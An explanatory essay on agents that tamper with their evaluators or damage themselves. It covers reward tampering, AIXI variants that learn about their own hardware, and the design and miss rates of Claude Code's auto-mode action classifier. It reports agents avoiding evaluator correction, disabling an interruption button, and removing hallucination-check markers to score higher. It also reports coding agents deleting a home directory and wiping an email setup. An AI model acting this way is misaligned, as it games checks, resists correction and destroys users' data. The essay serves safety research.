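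Suppose a delivery robot's evaluator gives it 1 point per parcel. The robot can spend the day delivering 10 parcels, or it can edit the evaluator to give 1,000 points for standing still, then stand still. If the evaluator running in each future scores that future, delivering is worth 10 and editing is worth 1,000, so the robot edits. If the present evaluator scores both futures, delivering is still worth 10, but editing is worth 0 because no parcels arrive.

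An ordinary reinforcement learning agent maximises the first of these sums, and an agent that relies on its present evaluator maximises the second:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Σ R(S_t; Θ_now)

S_t is the state of the world at step t, and Θ_t is the evaluator's settings at that step. Changing the later settings can raise the first sum directly, but can affect the second only by changing what the agent does in the world.

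Everitt and colleagues trace this solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of itself. According to *Goedel Machines*, the program can rewrite its utility function, the formula for what it values, only after proving that the change is useful under its current utility function.

The agent also has to foresee what a change will do. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents that can alter how they choose or what they value. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives three conditions for such an agent to preserve its utility function. The agent must judge the future by its current function, it must be able to predict how a modification will affect its later choices, and the function itself must not favour modification. The whisky drinker had a correct and stable reward, but it didn't account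 for how drinking would affect its later actions.

### When the present evaluator is wrong

An agent that protects its evaluator also protects the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot's shortest route runs through the corrosive gas, which its trainers had never heard of, so its learned evaluator doesn't penalize entering the gas. The robot can deliver 10 parcels a day by this route and 8 by a detour. The corrosion is too slow to affect today's deliveries. The engineers then discover the danger and want to retrain the evaluator.

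If the robot lets the engineers change its evaluator, it will take the detour, which is worth 8 points under its present evaluator. If it avoids them, it can expect 10. So it avoids the engineers and keeps corroding, unless avoiding them would make it miss more than two deliveries.

Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in a gridworld. The user wants diamonds and no rocks in a goal area, but the evaluator rewards rocks instead of diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the evaluator, and stepping on either of two tiles flips one of its settings. An ordinary agent that plans perfectly would use the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds earn points, then collect everything. An agent that judges the future by its present evaluator, and foresees that a correction would change its later actions, doesn't use the tiles, but it also avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

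One remedy is to make the agent ignore how a correction would affect its later choices. It then plans as if it would always follow its present evaluator. The delivery robot would expect 10 parcels whether or not it let the engineers retrain it, so it would have no reason to avoid them. In the gridworld, such an agent neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. But it also has no reason to prevent accidental changes. If a faulty update were about to garble its evaluator, it would still expect 10 parcels. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the evaluator from accidents or to let the user change it.

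They suggest that some versions of Sarsa may naturally take such changes into account and that Q-learning may ignore them. Results from another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds fit this idea. The agent had to cross a tile that stopped it half the time, but it could take a longer route to press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from how it actually behaves, learned to press the button. Rainbow with Q-learning, which had drunk the whisky, was indifferent to interruptions and left the button alone, after the researchers made a small change to how it learned from interrupted moves.

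Everitt and colleagues also consider an agent that treats the user's feedback as evidence of what the user wants, instead of treating its current evaluator as final. In the gridworld, this agent visits the user as soon as possible. This is much closer to what people hope for from a learned evaluator, but the designers have to specify how feedback relates to the user's wishes. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. It might also interrogate the user by force to get information.

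Everitt and colleagues' conclusions depend on several assumptions, including that the evaluator influences the world only through the agent's actions and that some working evaluator always exists. The second assumption excludes an accident that crashes the evaluator altogether. They also leave it to later work to turn their designs into practical learning algorithms.

### Partially embedded agents

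*Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) studies agents that can affect some of their own parts as well as their surroundings. These agents fall between Alexei, who can't reach his own machinery, and Emmy, who is wholly part of her world. The paper identifies six parts such an agent might tamper with: the reward signal, the function that calculates it, the observation, the function that produces it, the agent's belief about the world, and the procedure that updates this belief.

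The agent's incentives depend on what its reward is calculated from. A cleaning robot that loses points for seeing dirt can avoid the penalty by closing its eyes. If the penalty depends on whether the robot believes there is dirt, closing its eyes won't help, because it will still believe the dirt is there. But it could avoid the penalty by editing that belief in its memory. The ReQueST agent had no such reason to disturb the red blocks, since its reward came from people's ratings.

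Majha and colleagues tested a computable approximation of AIXI on four of these kinds of tampering. They placed the agent in grids 7 to 20 tiles wide, each with a tile that altered part of the agent. In one version, stepping on the tile set every later reward to about 10^16. In others, it changed the reward function or made the agent see gold wherever it went. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while weaker ones sometimes missed it.

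This is good evidence that a capable planner will tamper when it has an easy way to do so. It is weak evidence about whether an agent could find a way to tamper in real hardware, because the researchers built the opportunity into a single tile. The experiments also didn't cover tampering with beliefs.

### Testing modified copies

An agent that can try a change on a copy of itself doesn't have to predict the effect. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for coding agents that rewrite their own programs. Schmidhuber's machine would have to prove that a change will help, which is impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead.

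The system starts with one agent, made of a language model that never changes and a Python program that gives the model tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants. This agent analyses logs of its earlier attempts, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts 10 programming tasks in a sandbox with strict time limits, and more if it does well. The system adds the copy to the archive only if the copy runs and can still edit code.

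The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real Python projects, and the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. But in the SWE-bench experiment, only 51.3% of the modified copies kept the basic ability to edit code.

If an agent edited its only copy with those odds each time, it would have about a 1 in 28 chance of still being able to edit code after five changes. Here, a broken copy wastes only some computing time, because the undamaged parent is still in the archive. Each copy is tested after it is edited, so nobody has to work out beforehand which edits are fatal, though the engineers had to decide which abilities a copy must keep.

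Discarding broken copies wasn't enough by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always built on the latest working version, the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0%, and the share of working copies fell to 32.5%. A version that could still edit code, but badly, became the parent of the next one. With the full archive, the system could go back to an earlier agent.

Later systems extend this method. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of an agent's descendants to decide which agents to modify. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent can also compare its failures on several tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's. In *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), agents can rewrite the procedure that generates their improvements.

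| System | Tasks | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 93.2% |
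| Hyperagents | Polyglot, full set | 8.4% | 26.7% |

The Huxley and Mendel scores come from the same experiments by Liu and colleagues, with the same starting agents and language model. The other rows aren't directly comparable with them.

In the main *Hyperagents* experiments, the agents could not change the tests or the rule for choosing which agents to build on. This helped them recognise damage. One agent, which had learned to keep notes on its results, recorded that its accuracy at predicting which research papers a conference would accept had dropped from 61% to 52% after an overcorrection, and that it was now accepting 94% of papers. It could notice this decline and rewrite its instructions to fix it because it could not change the tests.

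### An agent that defeated its own check

Testing copies is only as reliable as the tests. The 2025 team also used their system to stop a language model from making up tool calls. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote a command and a successful result as ordinary text without running anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's program add special markers to the log whenever the agent used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

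One modified agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored 2 after only two changes, but it had removed the markers from its code despite an instruction not to change them. The check then had nothing to detect, and the model could go on inventing results.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the code was visible. But the check relied on information from a program that the agent could edit. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the agent tampered with the evaluator's input, not the evaluator itself. Testing the copy couldn't reveal the damage, because the damaged copy got the highest score.

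Tests can also miss harm to abilities they don't measure. Liu and colleagues took the agent that the Huxley-Gödel Machine had developed on Polyglot and tested it on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repairs. It solved 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 16.7% for the original agent. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but it didn't show up in the Polyglot score.

### Where copying doesn't help

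Software is easy to copy, so engineers can test a new walking policy in a simulator and restore the old one if it fails. Damage to a real robot is harder to undo because its body can't be copied so easily. If the new policy cracks the robot's only ankle joint, restoring the old policy won't repair it. A spare robot would help if its owner could accept damage to it.

A copy can also do lasting harm if its actions reach beyond the sandbox. For example, a coding agent that tests a command on a copy of a database can't take back an email sent to a customer during the test. Liu and colleagues gave their agents no network access and read-only access to the host computer's files. They warn that if a self-modifying agent can reach live systems or storage outside its container, its changes may be hard to trace or reverse.

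Live-SWE-agent, another successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, changes its own tools in the middle of a task. An agent like this can still keep a backup but has less time to find out whether a change was harmful. If the change slowly corrupts its memory, the backups may contain the same errors by the time anyone notices.

The archive also has to survive. Low-level operations like the ones Arthur couldn't submit for approval can wear out the drive that stores it, and an anvil can destroy the agent and all its copies if they are on one computer.

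## Versions of AIXI that can learn about their own hardware

An agent with only one computer can't test an anvil's effects on a copy of itself. It has to predict how the damage would affect its later choices, but AIXI's formula assumes that AIXI will choose perfectly in every later cycle. Researchers have tried several changes to the formula that might let AIXI learn that damage can stop it from choosing perfectly.

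### What a theory of embedding should supply

AIXI's formula makes clear how an agent like Alexei, the video-game player, can learn and choose well. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant ask for an equally clear account of Emmy, who is part of the world she acts in. They divide the problem into four overlapping areas.

The research area closest to the anvil problem is embedded world-models, the study of how an agent can model a world that is larger than itself and contains it. AIXI treats itself as separate from the world it models. An agent could instead keep one description of its own thoughts, another of the physical world, and a "bridging hypothesis" that connects them, for instance that its thinking stops when a certain chip breaks. Such an agent could represent what the anvil would do to it. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure that this is the right structure and doubt that babies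 learn this way.

Robust delegation is the problem of how an agent can rely on a later version of itself, or on a successor it builds, to pursue the same goals. This problem includes damage to code and evaluators. Subsystem alignment, which deals with parts of an agent that develop their own goals, is less relevant to broken hardware.

The remaining area is decision theory, where an agent that knows about itself can reason its way into a bad choice. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so would leave it better off, and otherwise takes the $10. Now suppose it proves the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". It then takes the $5. The statement is now true, even the part about the $10, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is never met.

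The reasoning looks circular, but Löb's theorem makes it valid. If a logical system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the statement. So an agent that searches for long enough always finds the bad proof and takes the $5. The same kind of proof could lead it to choose a damaging action that earns a small reward. An agent that knows its own program may therefore still fail to protect itself.

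### Recomputing past choices

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. Suppose the robot earns 4 points an hour in the corridor. In a radioactive room it would earn 10 if it moved as it intended, but it earns only 2 because it moves erratically.

Ordinary AIXI records the erratic moves as its own actions and correctly learns that they earn little. It also correctly predicts that good moves would earn 10, and it keeps going back because it assumes it will make good moves next time. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky for much the same reason.

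AIXI's definition doesn't strictly require this behaviour, because it doesn't specify what AIXI does after an action it would never have chosen. The usual extension has AIXI accept such an action as part of its history and choose the best next action. AIXI then behaves like someone who takes over the controller after watching a friend play a video game badly, and who doesn't treat the friend's mistakes as evidence about the rules of the game.

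Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI would drop the anvil, until they noticed that they were extending the definition differently. Together they developed an alternative that Wyeth now calls "hardened AIXI", after the hardening of electronics against radiation. It ignores the record of its past actions and works out what it would have chosen at each step, using only its observations and rewards:

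a*(t) = π(a*(1), e(1), ..., a*(t-1), e(t-1))

Here π is AIXI's policy, e(1) is the first observation with its reward, and a*(t) is the recomputed choice at step t. The agent starts with its first choice, uses it to recompute the second, and continues up to the present. This slows the computation of a good approximation by a factor of roughly the number of steps so far.

Suppose the robot's recomputed choice was to turn right, but its camera shows that it turned left. Ordinary AIXI would record a left turn, which matches the picture. Hardened AIXI records the right turn, so it needs a hypothesis about the world that explains the mismatch. If mismatches happen only in radioactive rooms, a short program can predict them. The agent learns that choosing good moves in those rooms earns 2 points, so it stays in the corridor.

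### What the theorem proves

Wyeth proved that this agent deals with interference as well as AIXI deals with any other feature of a world. Let μ be the world and f a rule that gives the probability that each chosen action turns into some other action. The rule can depend on everything that has happened so far. Let μ_f be a world with the same interference built into it, so that the agent always sends the action it chose but the world may respond to a different one. If π_H is the hardened policy, then

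V(f∘π_H, μ) = V(π, μ_f)

On the left, interference changes the hardened agent's actions before they reach the world. On the right, ordinary AIXI fully controls its actions, but the interference is built into the world it acts in. Every sequence of observations and rewards is equally likely in both cases, so the two agents expect the same total reward.

Suppose interference reverses one turn in ten, and a right turn earns 1 point. Both agents average 0.9 points by choosing right. After a reversal, both continue from a history in which they chose right, whereas ordinary AIXI in the left-hand case would continue from a history in which it chose left.

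If the world and the interference both follow computable rules, the combined world is one AIXI already considers. AIXI can therefore learn about a fault in its computer just as it learns about a faulty wire to its legs. It still doesn't represent its choices as products of its computer, and learns only when they stop taking effect in the world.

### From harmless tampering to the anvil

Wyeth adds an informal argument about anvils, which aren't part of the theorem. Engineers teach the agent about the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its computer before they give it any powerful equipment. Each time they hold a magnet to a chip, the robot's arm does something other than what the agent chose. The shortest explanation is that the laws of physics that govern other objects also determine when the chip interferes with the agent's actions. From those laws, the agent predicts that a crushed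 chip would interfere permanently, perhaps with zero reward from then on, so it puts the anvil down.

Physics determines what the chip does even when nobody is tampering with it, but Wyeth expects the agent to avoid the mistake of concluding that its choices never matter. When the chip is working normally, the recomputed choice predicts the arm's movement perfectly, while predicting it from the chip's physics is extremely hard. The hypothesis that the agent controls the arm therefore gains weight whenever the agent does control it.

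It is a conjecture that experience with magnets would teach the agent what an anvil would do to it. All the interference it has experienced was temporary, so Bensinger could repeat his objection that AIXI will expect the old pattern to continue. The reply that this would require an exception to physics is stronger here than in the original dispute, because the agent has had to learn how the chip works to predict the mismatches. But it may have learned only that magnets cause brief trouble, and nobody has proved how much tampering it would need to experience to learn about anvils.

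The argument also assumes that engineers have built a very good approximation of AIXI. A real machine's choices would improve as it got more computing power, so it might recompute an old decision, get a better answer, and mistake its earlier error for interference. It could then conclude that having more computing power reduces interference, and start to seek more computing power. Wyeth suspects that some approximations would do this but hasn't been able to prove it.

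For this to work, the engineers must tamper with the parts that affect the agent's choices, in ways that wear off. The agent needs a camera or other sensors that show what its body actually did. It also needs an accurate memory of its observations, because it can't recompute its choices from garbled records. Finally, the agent must normally get more reward than the zero it expects after permanent interference.

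However, once the engineers have shown the agent that its hardware matters, it works out for itself which objects could break the hardware, so nobody has to rate the anvil or punish the agent for lifting it. This could protect it from some dangers that the engineers don't know about, such as the corrosive gas, if it knows more chemistry than they do.

### Predicting actions along with observations

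A simpler way to make AIXI treat itself as part of the world is to have its programs predict its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI, and they looked for failures in it. A program also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the agent's actions, so those actions become evidence about the world.

This can mislead the agent. Suppose it is holding either an iron anvil or a foam copy, and it gives each possibility 50%. The foam program gives a 50% probability that the agent will let go, and the iron program gives 1%. When joint AIXI considers letting go, it weights each program by the probability that program gave to the action. Foam now gets 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98%, so letting go looks safe only because the agent is considering it.

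Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a simple world where each reward copies the preceding action. For some sequences of actions, it never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will match the action. If its confidence kept falling back to 99%, for example, the probability it gave to every reward matching would shrink towards zero. Ordinary AIXI learns this world easily because it treats the actions as given and predicts only the rewards.

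The remedy is to rescale the probabilities. Suppose programs that predict a reward of 1 have 60% of the probability, programs that predict a reward of 0 have 10%, and programs that produce nothing have the other 30%. Rescaling turns the first two figures into about 86% and 14%. With this change, joint AIXI provably learns to predict any deterministic computable world, regardless of who chooses the actions, but the theorem applies only when observations never stop. Rescaling also removes one way for the agent to represent its own death, because Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing 30% as the chance of death.

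Neither result settles how joint AIXI would behave when it chooses its own actions. The original version fails only on sequences that aren't computable, but AIXI's choices aren't computable either, so Wyeth and Hutter can't rule out that the agent would produce such a sequence. They assumed the worst case because they had no useful guarantee about its choices. The positive result covers the agent's own choices only in worlds without chance. As with ordinary AIXI, it also guarantees nothing about actions the agent never takes, such as dropping an anvil.

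### Putting the agent among its own hypotheses

Much of this difficulty arises because AIXI is more powerful than any program it considers, so none of those programs can describe AIXI's behaviour exactly. Reflective AIXI removes this limitation with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it.

Such questions can lead to paradoxes. If two players of rock-paper-scissors each predict the other's move and play the move that beats it, no pair of definite predictions can be correct. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering at random when necessary, so each player might play each move a third of the time. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that if the hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, the best policy is also a program of this kind.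 The agent can then consider worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself.

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that an ordinary program can keep revising its answers until they are right, although it can't tell when they are. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underrated approach. It still needs unlimited computing power, and there are many possible oracles, with no obvious way to choose between them. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) adds that it is hard to justify assuming that all the agents in a world share one oracle.

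None of this yields a result about self-damage. Reflective AIXI can represent a world that contains a computer like its own, but it still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step, so it could keep returning to the radioactive room.

Self-AIXI, introduced by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, does not make that assumption. It has one set of hypotheses about the world and another about its own policy. At each step, it picks the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts it will. In this respect it resembles Sarsa, which learned to avoid the whisky. If Self-AIXI has seen itself move erratically in radioactive rooms, it should expect to do so again and value the room at 2 points instead of 10.

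Catt and colleagues didn't test this. They proved that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, but the proof assumes that the agent's own choice rule produces all its actions, so it doesn't cover actions altered by radiation. The proof also requires the agent's policy to be among its hypotheses, which reflective oracles can make possible. It needs a further condition that Catt and colleagues find plausible but didn't prove, and Wyeth objects that this condition practically assumes the conclusion.

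An example called "sink or swim" illustrates the objection. An agent on an island wants to reach another one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 4, arriving is worth 10 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is only a 30% chance that it will choose to swim, jumping in is worth 3, so it stays and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI would jump in at once, because it assumes that it will act well. The same assumption leads it back into the radioactive room. Wyeth sees an inherent trade-off here, and there is no obvious way for an agent to know in advance which kind of situation it is in.

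### Agents as part of the universe

Wyeth's later proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines a reflective oracle with joint prediction and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. If interference occasionally replaces the chosen action with a random one, the agent can learn to allow for this without recomputing its past. But if a fault always swaps left and right before the action is recorded, an agent trying to go left will still choose left and so go right, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to choose right.

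Wyeth also published a proof that self-reflective AIXI performs almost as well as possible if it is almost certain that it will keep following its own rule. The proof is now marked as broken because the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. So there is an argument that this agent would cope with damaged hardware, but no valid proof that it behaves well even when its hardware is sound.

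Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012 with space-time embedded intelligence. In their most extreme model, the agent is a group of bits in the memory of the machine that computes the universe. Any event can overwrite those bits, so the model can represent every kind of self-damage. But it assumes so little that Wyeth and Hutter doubt its usefulness as a theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that its way of measuring an agent requires us to imagine a superintelligent designer who chooses the bits from outside the universe. Such a designer would presumably avoid bits that lead to their own destruction, but this doesn't explain how an agent inside the universe could learn to avoid destroying itself.

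*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, on which Hutter also worked, describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. Its main results are about interactions between agents. Two identical agents deciding whether to cooperate can each reason that the other will probably make the same choice, so both cooperate. The paper also proves that a preference for short programs leads an agent to expect other agents to resemble it, because a universe with similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

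These results are about cooperation rather than self-damage, but the reasoning might help with the anvil problem. An agent that expects similar machines to behave alike could see another robot stop moving after an anvil crushes its computer, and infer that an anvil would stop it too. It could learn this without any tampering. Nobody has yet turned this reasoning into a theorem about self-protection.

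In July 2026, AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that Wyeth helped to start, still listed among its open questions how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve. It described generalisation around traps as central to alignment, and criticised textbook reinforcement learning for assuming that there are no traps.

Wyeth had suggested in March, in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, that objections about embedding may matter less for the current kind of AI progress, because systems are improving themselves mostly by speeding up software engineering and less by rewriting their own minds. This is reasonable for self-improvement but less reassuring about self-damage, since a coding agent can corrupt its memory file without redesigning itself. None of these theories yet describes an agent with limited computing power that could foresee the consequences of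 such an action.

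## The classifier that approves Claude Code's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can delete the files it is working on or break the computer it runs on. Anthropic guards against this without any theory of embedded agents. In a setting called auto mode, a second language model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, reviews many of Claude's actions before they run and blocks those it judges irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Christiano's approval-directed agent also has its actions judged in advance, but the classifier can only block actions that Claude proposes. The classifier is a general-purpose model following written instructions, whereas the Atari blocker learned one kind of catastrophe from labelled examples.

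Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is now the default on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code when used in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

### Approval fatigue

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. People who approve requests that often stop paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue.

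Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later acceptance rate of 97%. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them, and users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Many users had also arranged to see fewer requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the terminal version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off.

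Anthropic tested people's attention directly by paying 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

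The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about one in twenty.

This is strong evidence that tired people make poor reviewers of routine requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them. The study provides less evidence about subtle dangers, because every planted command was clearly dangerous, and it can't show how people or the classifier would handle a command that is harmful only on one machine.

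The mathematical guarantees for agents that ask a mentor assume that the mentor's answers don't get worse with repetition. These testers' answers did get worse, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

### From a command to a decision

Claude Code handles some actions without the classifier. It lets Claude read files and edit most files in its working directory, and it applies any rules the user has written about particular commands. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow almost any code, because they would keep the commands most likely to do damage from reaching the classifier.

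The classifier receives the user's messages, Claude's earlier actions (apart from simple lookups) and the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations or the output of commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that Claude couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision, the danger Farquhar and colleagues saw in letting an agent explain its plans to an overseer. Anthropic removed the output because it may include hostile instructions from a web page or file.

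When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Even in the chosen version, if Claude cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether Claude found the name in a list or made it up.

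Claude Code fills one of these gaps itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved changes to a project, it checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly classifies whether to block the action, without reasoning, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the result is to block, the second stage processes the same material again and reasons about it before the final decision. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage is rarely needed.

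| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Out of 1,000 harmless calls, the fast stage would flag 85 and the careful stage would release 81 of them. But the careful stage also releases some dangerous actions that the fast stage flagged. Saunders and colleagues faced the same tradeoff between false alarms and misses when they set the threshold of their Atari blocker, and they preferred to begin with too many false alarms. Anthropic accepted more misses because users who are interrupted too often tend to turn the protection off.

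### Rules, exceptions and consent

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose, and Anthropic sets out the order in which they apply. Hard rules block an action whatever the user says. The built-in hard rule covers sending private data to outsiders. Soft rules block destructive actions that a user might want, such as a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared project. Exceptions then allow some harmless actions that a soft rule would block. Finally, the user can override a soft rule by asking for the exact action, as in "force-push this branch". A general request like "clean up the repo" isn't specific enough.

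In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", and Claude tried to delete branches on the remote server. The classifier should block this, because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, Claude Code refuses the action and lets Claude continue with other work. At launch, it ended the run instead. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier returns no usable verdict.

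False alarms are tolerable because Claude typically has to retry only once after each one. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 calls, the classifier would stop about 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so most of its blocks would be mistakes.

### What the samples measure

About 40 of the 10,000 calls (0.4%) were false alarms, and all the calls came from Anthropic's own employees. The sample is large enough to show that auto mode rarely interrupted these people. Customers with unusual tools or servers may see more false alarms, and the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier misses dangerous actions.

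The 52 overreaching actions also came from real sessions. An employee had refused each one at the time, or it was flagged afterwards, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. A 17% miss rate means the classifier missed about nine of the 52. With so few cases, the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed change as permission for a force push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions, but every attempt made the classifier worse overall.

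The 1,000 synthetic cases were all attempts to leak data, so they provide almost no evidence about damage. All three sets of figures come from a classifier that ran on the model Sonnet 4.6. The classifier now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has added many rules.

Anthropic also looked at customers' sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and had another model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Unlike the testers' sessions, these involved real work. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

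Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. It also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a set that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement was not limited to examples Anthropic had seen. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's article of the same name, Willison (2026) points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation.

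### Two agents that broke their own tools

None of these samples includes a separate count of self-damage, but there are well-documented accidents to compare with the rules. In December 2025, a developer asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. Claude ran a command that deleted three of the project's directories and "~/", which stands for the user's home directory. The developer's Reddit post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, lists what the home directory contained, including documents, stored passwords and Claude's own credentials.

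Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* adds that Claude Code could then no longer connect to the servers that run its language model. Docker sells a product that isolates coding agents, so it has an interest in such stories, but the original post also mentions the deleted credentials. The agent had cut off its own access to the model on that machine, though the model itself was unharmed.

The December command should not get through today. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of the rules that Anthropic published at launch, which treat the home directory as outside the project. The user asked to clean up packages and didn't name the home directory, so they hadn't consented to its deletion. In the current version, a fixed check normally handles this command instead of the classifier. The check covers commands that delete the home directory, the root of the file system,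 the working directory and a few other "critical paths". In a terminal, Claude Code asks the user and refuses the deletion if nobody answers within two minutes.

So engineers wrote a check by hand for one of the clearest cases of self-damage, instead of leaving it to the learned evaluator. This is sensible because the list of critical directories is short and a mistake could do so much damage. The check also accounts for how the shell will interpret a command, which matters in another accident that Docker describes. Claude had created a directory named "~" by mistake. When it tried to remove the directory, the shell expanded the name to the user's home directory and deleted that instead. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some deletions.

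In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) describe a less clear-cut accident. They gave several agents their own email accounts and virtual machines, and invited twenty researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. One agent, Ash, ran on the program OpenClaw with the language model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who wasn't its owner asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting single emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup. The researcher confirmed this twice, and Ash went ahead.

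Ash lost access to its mail until its owner reinstalled the software, but the email was still on the provider's server. Shapira and colleagues compare the mistake to the frame problem, the old AI problem of working out what an action will change and what it will leave alone. Ash didn't consider that the reset would also leave its owner without the email software, which had taken a long time to install.

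Auto mode's rules would cover this accident less well. They block Claude from removing anything it didn't create during the session, unless the user has named it. Here someone had named it and confirmed the request, so the outcome would depend on whether that person counted as the user. As with Christiano's Hugh, the protection is limited by what the person giving approval knows. A careful owner would have refused, but one who didn't know what the reset would remove might have agreed.

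### How much self-damage the rules cover

Anthropic's documentation lists more than forty kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. Most of these blocks protect the user, other people or shared computers. The agent also benefits, because it uses the same files and machine as the user.

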